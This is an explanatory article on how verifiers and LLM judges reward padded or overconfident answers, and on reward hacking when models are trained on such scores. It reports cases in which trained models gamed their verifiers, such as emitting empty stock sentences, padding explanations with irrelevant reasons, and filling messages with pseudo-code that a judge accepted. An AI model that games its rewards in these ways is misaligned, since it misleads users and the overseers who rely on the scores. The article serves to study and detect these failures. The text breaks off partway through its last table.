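# Detecting verbose padding and confidence inflation in language-model answers scored by a verifier

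## Verifiers, padding and confidence inflation defined

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often score the models' answers automatically with a program or model called a verifier. The score may determine which of several answers a user receives, or which behaviour further training strengthens. Padding and confidence inflation can raise an answer's score without improving the answer. Padding is words that add no information, and confidence inflation is wording that sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

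"What is the capital of Australia?" is a convenient example. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, include it in a test set of questions that need only a short answer, because chatbots tend to surround the fact with disclaimers and extra context. Consider three possible answers:

- "Canberra."
- "Great question! Australia has several famous cities, and many people wonder which of them is the capital. The capital of Australia is Canberra. In summary, Canberra is Australia's capital city."
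- "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney. I have checked this against official sources."

A good verifier would give the short answer full marks, score the long one no higher, and give the one naming Sydney the lowest score. Whether a real verifier does this depends largely on how much of the text it receives.

### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifiers extract the final answer from the text, put it into a standard form and test whether it equals a reference answer. For code, they run the program against a set of tests. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses an exact text match for some questions, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for others, and code tests for programming tasks. For the remaining questions, a language model receives the question, the true answer and the proposed answer, but not the reasoning that led to the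 proposed answer, and replies yes or no.

A checker that extracts the word "Canberra" treats the short and padded answers alike, and it rejects "Sydney" however confidently the answer is worded. Its usual mistake is to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

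Many questions have no reference answer, so the verifier has to judge the text itself. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish pointwise scoring, in which the verifier scores a single answer, from pairwise scoring, in which it picks one of two answers. In both cases the verifier usually receives the whole text, including padding such as "Great question!" and confidence markers such as "definitely". LLM judges also tend to err towards accepting answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

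A reward model also takes in the question and the full answer, but it returns a number. Developers commonly build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single score. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. For each pair the training procedure minimises

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the other's. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula constrains only the difference between the two scores. It also contains nothing about why the person chose as they did. If people picked longer answers because those answers contained more, a model that learned to reward length for its own sake could fit much of the same data.

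A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the question and the earlier steps. Comparing whole solutions then requires combining the step scores, for instance by taking the last one, the lowest one or their product. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score.

A rubric divides the judgement into weighted criteria, which an LLM judge usually marks. In the test set of *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the judge receives one criterion and the task context, such as a question with its answer, and returns 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. A rubric for the Australian question might have one criterion for naming Canberra and another for mentioning that Sydney is larger. An answer can meet the second criterion only by adding text, and any further text does not lower the score unless another criterion covers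 concision. The medical and science experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show a related pattern, in which completeness rose during training while factual correctness and conciseness fell.

### Choosing an answer and training on a score

The more direct use of a score is best-of-n selection. A language model produces n answers to the same question, the verifier scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 71.5% to 90.0% when an LLM verifier chose among sampled answers, with no change to the model that wrote them.

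Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy, which is the model in training, produces answers, the verifier scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and computes for each answer

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

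Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. Gupta and Joshi note that the procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

A simple decomposition makes it clear which mistakes matter. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who built a training environment with deliberately planted judge biases, write a judge's score as

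score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is the part of the error that depends on features of the answer, such as its length or tone, and noise is the rest.

Suppose a verifier scores answers out of 10 and adds 0.2 points for every hundred words. Four answers to one question might then score as follows (the figures are invented).

| Answer | Words | True quality | Noise | Score without bonus | Length bonus | Final score |
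|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8.0 | −0.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| B | 400 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| C | 150 | 7.0 | +0.2 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| D | 250 | 6.0 | +0.1 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 6.6 |

The bonus changes the best-of-4 selection from A to B, which raises the winning score by 0.5 but lowers the quality of the answer the user receives by 0.4. Even a bonus of 0.09 points per hundred words would have been enough to change the winner. Adding the same number of points to all four answers would not have changed it, because selection depends only on the differences between their scores.

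In the same example, A has a training advantage of 1.03 and B has 0.59 without the length bonus. With the bonus, A drops to 0.56 and B rises to 1.15. The algorithm still makes both answers more likely, but it now pushes the policy about twice as hard towards the 400-word answer as towards the better 50-word one. It repeats this push on every question where the same bonus applies.

In best-of-n selection, drawing more answers makes the problem worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's worth. As n grows, the sample is more likely to contain an answer that the verifier badly overrates and therefore selects. Under fairly general assumptions, they prove that as n increases, true quality either keeps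 moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. In the harmful case, it rises and then falls while the verifier's score keeps climbing. The problem comes from errors in the verifier's ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) includes a proof that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n.

Noise can mislead selection just as bias can, since a random error may give a wrong answer the highest score. In training, however, a policy can learn to exploit a bias, for example by writing longer answers, but it cannot learn to exploit random errors. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, although with a limited training budget they can also lower the final result. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger may halt its progress or reverse it.

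This outcome is generally called reward hacking. The policy raises its measured score while the quality that the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. In the notation of Wang, Hao and colleagues, the average bias term grows during training and average true quality does not. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) connect reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They consider exploiting surface features, such as verbosity, the most common form of reward hacking.

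### Padding

Padding is content that a reader could delete without losing anything needed to answer the question. The definition leaves out word count because a ten-word answer may contain more padding than a 400-word one.

Two published definitions come close to this one. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call a response verbose if someone could compress it into fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process) while keeping its meaning. Borisov and colleagues write a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient, and count how many characters a model produces beyond it. Suppose a model adds a well-written paragraph on the history of Canberra to the answer above. Compression would have to preserve the paragraph's meaning, so the first definition allows it, but under the second definition all of it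 is excess because the minimal answer is "Canberra". The second approach is closer to what a verifier ought to measure, and it also explains why the same paragraph would not be padding if the user had asked how Canberra became the capital.

Both studies needed an assumption about how much the question requires. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had three tokens or fewer, so they could treat any longer response as verbose. Borisov and colleagues used only prompts with an obvious short answer, and warn that without such a baseline, a length measure mixes necessary content with unnecessary content. A simple length count works in both studies because the researchers chose questions with short answers.

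Padding takes several forms. Borisov and colleagues mention restating the prompt, generic caveats and stock openings such as "Great question!". Zhang and colleagues sorted verbose answers by hand into five types: repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, being vague, giving needless detail and adding needless formatting. Not all of these are padding as defined here. In one of their examples, the question asks for the size of a dataset, which is 3,029, and the model answers "It is very large". Deleting words can't make that a good answer, because the required content is missing. Listing candidates is a borderline case. When a model names a pig, a donkey and a rabbit in answer to a question about one costume, the extra items cover a guess, and a lenient verifier may give credit if one of them matches.

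### Confidence inflation

Confidence inflation is the expression of more certainty than an answer's chance of being right supports. Strong wording alone does not establish inflation, because the answer may be as likely to be right as the wording implies. If a model writes "I am certain" in a hundred answers and 70 of them are right, it expresses close to 100% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. If it had written "I think" in the same answers, there might be no inflation.

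Researchers do not all measure the gap against the same thing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses accuracy: the confidence a model states should match the rate at which it is correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead compares how decisive each sentence sounds with the model's own internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is

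faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

A model with high internal confidence in Sydney could write "definitely Sydney" and score well on this measure while still misleading the user, so accuracy is the better standard for a verifier. The absolute value also penalises understatement as heavily as overstatement, even though only overstatement is inflation.

A single confident error therefore proves little. A model whose firm statements are right 95 times in 100 will still make five firm mistakes, even if it barely inflates its confidence. Inflation can be measured over many answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15.22% of strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were wrong. Answers can also convey too much confidence without emphatic wording, since readers may take a plain statement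 as a confident one. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that 75.3% of the wrong answers from five models contained no hedge (wording that signals doubt).

Confidence inflation also includes unsupported claims of having checked an answer. If a model writes "I have checked this against official sources" but consulted none, the claim is unsupported even if the answer is correct.

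### Why neither requires intent

Training on a flawed score is enough to produce padded or overconfident answers, even without any attempt to fool the verifier. For example, if a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training therefore favours the guess. Because the checker ignores wording, sounding certain doesn't lower the guess's score.

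Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated the mechanism by deliberately altering a verifier. They trained small language models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer, and changed the verifier so that it also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". One model solved 85.6% of test problems at the first attempt when trained with the intact verifier, but 64.3% when trained with the altered one. With the altered verifier, its responses opened with "Certainly!" and mostly continued with sound arithmetic, but once nearly every response earned full reward, the model had little left to learn from. When trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the model still reached 82.2%.

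What a policy learns also depends on what it already does. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "python", a model that never produced the word during training did not learn to exploit the loophole and improved as if the checker were sound. The phrase "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of the model's responses before training, but those responses were worse than average at the arithmetic, so the policy dropped the phrase even though the checker would have accepted any answer containing it. Padding and confident wording are already common in what language models write, so a verifier that overrates them will probably reward them from the start of training.

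## How added length raises a verifier's score

A verifier that scores the whole text may give extra points for padding, while a checker that compares an extracted answer with a reference does not. Depending on the verifier's design, this bias can come from a reward model's training examples, from how a rubric or process reward model adds up points, or from limits on what an LLM judge can follow.

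### Preference data in which longer answers won

The comparisons that reward models train on can teach them to score longer answers higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes from technical question sites, and RLCD contains pairs in which a language model wrote one answer to be better and the other to be worse. Always picking the longer answer matches the preference label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, which is modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

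The reward models magnified the preference for longer answers. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues traced this to what was easy for the models to learn. On most training pairs, a reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores throughout training. When it scored one answer far above the other, the higher-scoring answer was usually the longer one. This was also true of most pairs where it confidently scored the wrong answer higher.

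Reinforcement learning against these reward models lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

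They then discarded the reward model and trained on length alone, with

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|.

Language models standing in for human raters preferred the WebGPT answers of the model trained on the length formula to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward model. On the other two datasets, the length formula did one percentage point better than the reward model. These raters may favour length, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. But length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones the formula produced. Training a policy to write more may also lead it to include more worthwhile content.

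The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and some reward models now penalise length. The finding about the obvious fix, balancing the data, is more durable. When Singhal and colleagues made longer and shorter answers win equally often, the correlation between length and reward disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, but the reward models also became less accurate. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

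### Criteria that reward presence

A rubric can reward length even if the judge is unbiased. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of computing the reward by adding up the points for every criterion the answer meets. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analyses, 90.2% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Extra text can therefore gain points in many ways but lose them in only a few.

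Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that when a criterion for a medical answer is marked only as met or not met, leaving a point out and getting it wrong both score zero. Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted criteria and a policy could add a claim about one of them, with probability p of being right. The claim raises the expected score by p/m, so even a wild guess helps. Zhu and colleagues instead give 1 for a correct claim, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. The expected change is then (2p − 1)/m, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Neither scheme penalizes padding that bears on none of the criteria.

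Zhu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for errors. The penalty raised its average on six medical benchmarks from 49.26 to 51.51, although the reward during training was lower, about 0.75 compared with 0.78 to 0.80. Part of that gap arises because wrong claims now lower the reward, so the benchmarks are better evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that without the penalty, the model earned credit by mentioning more material, some of it unsupported. They ran each setting only once, and scores outside medicine changed little or fell.

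Rubric training can lengthen or shorten answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses grew without limit once the researchers removed a length penalty, and correctness did not improve to match. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training shortened answers to health questions from an average of 683 tokens to 364. Rubrics written by people also shortened them, to 425. Presence criteria don't penalize extra content, but much of what an initially wordy policy writes may still earn no reward.

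### Recall, precision and excess

A small calculation shows exactly what a verifier misses when it only checks that the required content is there. Suppose that m reasons decide a case, and that an explanation cites k reasons, c of which are among the m. Then

recall = c/m, precision = c/k, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2c/(k + m).

Recall measures how much of the required content an answer includes, and precision measures how much of the answer's content is required. F1 combines the two. The scores below are for a case decided by three reasons.

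| Explanation | Reasons cited | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three reasons | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two of the three | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| The three and two irrelevant ones | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The three and five irrelevant ones | 8 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

A verifier that scores only recall gives the last explanation full marks. It ranks that explanation above the one containing only two correct reasons, whereas F1 ranks it below.

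Under recall, a policy that is unsure which reasons matter can sensibly cite all of them, because another reason can never lower the score. Under F1, adding a reason that has probability q of being relevant changes the expected score from 2c/(k + m) to 2(c + q)/(k + m + 1). The expected score rises only when q is greater than c/(k + m), half the current F1. F1 therefore discourages excess reasons much more than recall does, but an explanation with an F1 of 0.8 would still gain from another reason with a 45% chance of being relevant.

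### Training against verifiers with known errors

Studies of reward hacking usually have to estimate the true quality of an answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task for which a program can compute it. A language model receives a set of access rules, a request such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email, and the resulting decision to allow or block the request. It then explains the decision in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the level of authentication and whether the message contains personal data, with 124,416 possible combinations.

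To test whether a set of features accounts for a decision, the program holds those features fixed and tries every combination of the others. The set is sufficient if the decision never changes, and it is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. A second program lists the features that the explanation mentions. The true reward is the F1 score of that list against the minimal sufficient reasons, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision. When a decision has several minimal sufficient reasons, a feature from any of them counts as correct for precision, and recall is calculated against the one that the explanation covers best.

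Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways that resemble the shortcuts developers take. Before any training, they measured each version's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two answers, counting a tie as half an error. For 60 requests, they wrote explanations whose citations they controlled, including a faithful one, a partial one and a padded one that mentioned every feature.

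They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps while the exact verifier scored every answer in the background. The final test used 96 requests under rules absent from training. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Where a cell has two figures, each comes from a separate training run.

| Verifier | What it scores | Selection error | Final true reward | Features cited, start to end of training |
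|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | F1 against the minimal reasons | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall-only | Recall, without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | Whether the text states the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Noisy | F1, with 15% of features misread at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
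| Coarse | F1, with some related features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Outdated | F1 under rules with one missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| LLM judge | F1, with a language model listing the features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

(The judge's selection error comes from a second audit, on the rules used in training.)

The sufficiency verifier does not penalize padding, because a text that mentions every feature always determines the decision. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the held-out requests while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late answer cites eight features to explain why an email was blocked: the sender's role as an intern, the missing authentication, the read-only permission, the email tool, the personal data, the credentials, the public web domain and two earlier violations. Only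 three of them determined the decision. The verifier gave this answer 1.00, but its true reward was 0.55, as shown in the last row of the earlier table.

In the two sufficiency runs, the average explanation shrank from 65 words to 57 and from 68 to 58. It shrank similarly under the exact verifier, from 65 to 54 and from 67 to 50. The reward depended on the number of creditable items in the text, and the policy had learned to fit more reasons into fewer words. The surplus reasons are still padding, but counting words would not have detected them.

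The outcome-only verifier had by far the largest selection error but didn't produce padding. Nearly every answer stated the right decision and received the same score, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. Padding requires a verifier that overrates something the policy can produce more of. Overrating everything about equally does little harm. The LLM judge initially scored explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit the judge. But the judge ranked answers well, and training against it worked about as well as training against the exact verifier. The researchers tried only one judge, in one run.

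Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a second model family and several other changes. The sufficiency verifier lowered true reward relative to exact training in all 10 new runs, and by more than twice the standard error in 7 of them. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. In the new software, the recall-only verifier lowered true reward more than the sufficiency verifier did, by 0.122 against 0.083 under the same settings. A better starting model also made one loss larger, apparently because a weak model exploits the flaw less effectively. The results therefore support the direction of the effect well, at least for models of up to 4 billion parameters on this kind of task, but they don't establish its size.

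The paper recommends adding a precision term to any reward based on recall or sufficiency. It also helps to look at precision separately, because F1, which combines precision and recall, can hide padding. In a last test, on 80 decisions under real, publicly available access rules, the model trained to pad had the highest F1 of the six models compared (0.779), although the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision was 0.702.

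### Summed and minimum step scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the way those scores are combined can reward length. Reinforcement learning conventionally values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, and every extra step with a positive score raises that sum. In an invented example, a solution with three good steps that score 0.9 each totals 2.7, while a rambling one with ten steps that score 0.3 each totals 3.0 and wins. Using the lowest step score instead removes this reward for length, because an extra step can't raise a minimum. The good solution then wins by 0.9 to 0.3.

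*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared summing step scores with approximating their minimum in training on mathematics problems. The process reward model gave high scores to steps spent thinking about the problem and negative scores to faulty attempts at solving it. With summed scores, the policy learned to keep thinking without reaching a solution. Training collapsed at about step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged around 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Using the approximate minimum with the same reward model raised the average to 49.3.

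The minimum postponed reward hacking until about step 270. The policy then began giving empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". The process reward model scored each step from input that didn't show whether more steps followed, and a polite phrase contains no mistake. In a separate experiment, a different advantage calculation penalised answers with many steps, and the policy put an enormous number of tokens into a single step. Adding a reference-answer check on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average, 53.3.

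Even a check against a reference answer can let padding through. In a run that combined such a check with process rewards at double weight, some long, highly repetitive responses contained the right final answer. The check gave no bonus for repetition, but it marked each response correct as a whole, so training reinforced the repetition along with the answer. Performance collapsed within five training steps of the first such responses. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these responses no reward, but this helped little because the policy learned kinds of repetition that their detector missed.

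### Process reward models that ignore wording

Process reward models can look immune to padding in direct tests. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite existing solutions in more words while keeping the mathematics the same, then compared the scores before and after. The average change was −0.01 for a Qwen reward model and −0.03 for a Skywork one. Shortening the wording made equally little difference. Reasoning errors had less consistent effects. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork model's by only 0.15.

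Tiwari and colleagues then used models from the same two families as the only reward for training a small policy on AIME problems. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had reduced every answer to one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The lowest step score determined the reward in this run, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim has no faulty step to lower it. These answers closely resemble the empty ones that Cheng and colleagues saw.

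In the Skywork run, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out what raised the reward, Tiwari and colleagues reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy's answers after rewording. Style accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was so low that this share can hardly reflect much better mathematics. The policy may have learned to produce content that resembles a serious solution.

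### Answers too complex for the judge

In the cases so far, the verifier gave credit for something it could identify, but an LLM judge may also accept material because it can't understand it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the training of agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents worked in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. The verifier compared their actions with a correct sequence, using exact matching for items such as email identifiers and an LLM judge for free text.

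On search tasks, only the final message to the user counted. During training, an agent learned to fill this message with strings that looked like increasingly complex program code. In the published example, the user wants to know which contact appears in the most calendar events. The message promises to report the result, then gives long, tangled conditional instructions for counting attendees. The judge accepted the message even though it never names the contact.

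This is more extreme than ordinary padding because there was no answer to pad. As padding often does, the added material still made the text look like the product of work and made it harder to check. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a separate, task-independent check on the message's style.

### Why a static test and a training run can disagree

The longer wording that Tiwari and colleagues tested did not raise the score, yet policies trained on the same kind of reward model still learned to score highly without solving problems. One reason is that a static test scores a fixed set of texts, so it covers only the changes its designer thought of. The single empty sentence, for example, was not a wordier version of any existing solution. Froger and colleagues, who also checked their verifier by altering correct actions, note that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors".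 Arunkumar and colleagues did anticipate padding, since their audit included texts that mentioned every feature.

An average can also hide differences that matter in training. For the Skywork model, the effect of longer wording had a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so some of the longer versions gained. GRPO, which Tiwari and colleagues used, scales scores by the spread within a group, so small differences can count as much as large ones. If three wrong answers score 0.20 and a fourth scores 0.23 because of its style, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer that scores 1 among three zeros. A stylistic effect too small to matter in a static test can therefore steer training whenever the answers in a group are otherwise alike.

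Which rewarded pattern a policy exploits also depends on how often it already produces that pattern. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied LLM judges that accepted certain worthless answers as correct. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this first kind in only 6 of them. The policy hardly ever produced these answers naturally, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation. Chatbots already pad their answers often, so padding does not need to be planted.

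Question difficulty also matters. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward. If a judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.65, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.58. The ratio was somewhat smaller in the experiments, where a worthless answer gained about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. This may partly explain why Tiwari and colleagues' results were so stark, since they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems it could almost never solve. They also ran their wording test on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model but trained against a smaller version, so for that family the two experiments did not examine quite the same verifier.

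Finally, the policy changes during training, so earlier measurements go out of date. Lyu and colleagues could predict which pattern a policy would exploit first, but not what it would do afterwards. In four of the six runs with only two planted patterns, the policy first exploited the one it produced more often, although the judge accepted the other more readily. By step 300, the more readily accepted pattern had become dominant in three of those four runs.

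## How expressed confidence changes a verifier's score

An answer can sound sure of itself in several ways, and verifiers do not respond to all of them alike. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, any of these features can convey confidence:

- a strengthener, as in "The capital is definitely Sydney";
- a missing hedge, as in "The capital is Sydney" from a model that often gets such questions wrong;
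- a stated confidence level, as in "The capital is Sydney. Confidence: high";
- self-certification, as in "The capital is Sydney. I have checked this."

Strengtheners, confidence levels and claims of checking add words that a verifier might reward. Leaving out a hedge adds no words, so it helps an answer only if the verifier penalizes hedging. For both LLM judges and reward models, the penalty for hedging is larger and more consistent than any bonus for strong words.

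### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early benchmark for testing whether expressed confidence affects LLM judges. For the benchmark, GPT-4o edited existing answers to include strengtheners and hedges, drawn from the 20 of each that language models used most often. People checked the results and corrected any that read unnaturally.

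One part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and marks the candidate correct or incorrect. Each candidate comes in a plain, a strengthened and a hedged version. The main measure besides accuracy is

verdict switch rate = share of verdicts that change from correct to incorrect + share that change from incorrect to correct,

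with the plain version as the starting point. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted as correct, for 844 right and 156 wrong answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthened | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthened | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
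| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

Llama-3-8B, the smallest judge, accepted 95.0% of right answers when they were plain but only 47.8% when they contained a hedge. It accepted plain wrong answers more often than hedged right ones, even though it was given the reference answer. Adding a hedge changed its verdict on 47.4% of right answers, nearly always from correct to incorrect.

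No judge in the table accepted answers with strengtheners such as "definitely" noticeably more often than plain ones. Llama-3-8B accepted them less often, by 4.9 points for right answers and 14.8 points for wrong ones. A policy trained against most of these judges would therefore gain by dropping its hedges but would gain little by adding strengtheners.

Hedging right answers shifted the larger Llama judge by 3.0 points and the smaller one by 47.2. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a similar pattern for padding. A fixed, harmless string of extra text produced a verbosity bias of 0.547 in its weakest judge and about 0.13 in its strongest ones. But hedging can still sway a capable judge. GPT-4o rejected far more right answers when they contained a hedge, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers, right or wrong, when they were hedged.

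### Judging without a reference answer

The other part of EMBER has 823 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to an instruction, and the judge picks the better response without a reference. Llama-3-8B picked the right one 77.0% of the time when both were plain. Its accuracy fell to 46.8% when only the right response contained a hedge and rose to 94.1% when only the wrong one did. When both contained a hedge, accuracy was 78.9%, close to the plain result, although 22.1% of the individual choices had changed. This switch rate is worth reporting alongside accuracy because the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

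Hedges seemed to have almost no effect on Llama-3-70B when it had a reference answer. In the pairs, however, hedging the right response lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%. In another EMBER task, it compared GPT-4o's responses with those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on instructions where both, one or neither might be right. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when hedges were added to them. The three tasks differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that a judge relies more on tone when it has less other information to use.

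Other work suggests that judges without a reference are easier to mislead. They tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to earlier research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that such a judge measures how plausible an answer looks. Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. That test did not vary how confidently the answers were worded, so it does not show how much of the hedging penalty the same step would remove.

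### LLM reviewers in 2026

Newer LLM judges still penalize expressed doubt, as the older ones in EMBER did. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs as reviewers of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident and a hedged version, with instructions not to change the evidence or the scope of the claims. Each reviewer then scored every version separately from 1 to 10.

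In the table, the last column divides the number of papers whose confident version scored higher by the number whose hedged version did.

| Reviewer | Original | Confident version | Hedged version | Confident wins per hedged win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 2.7 |
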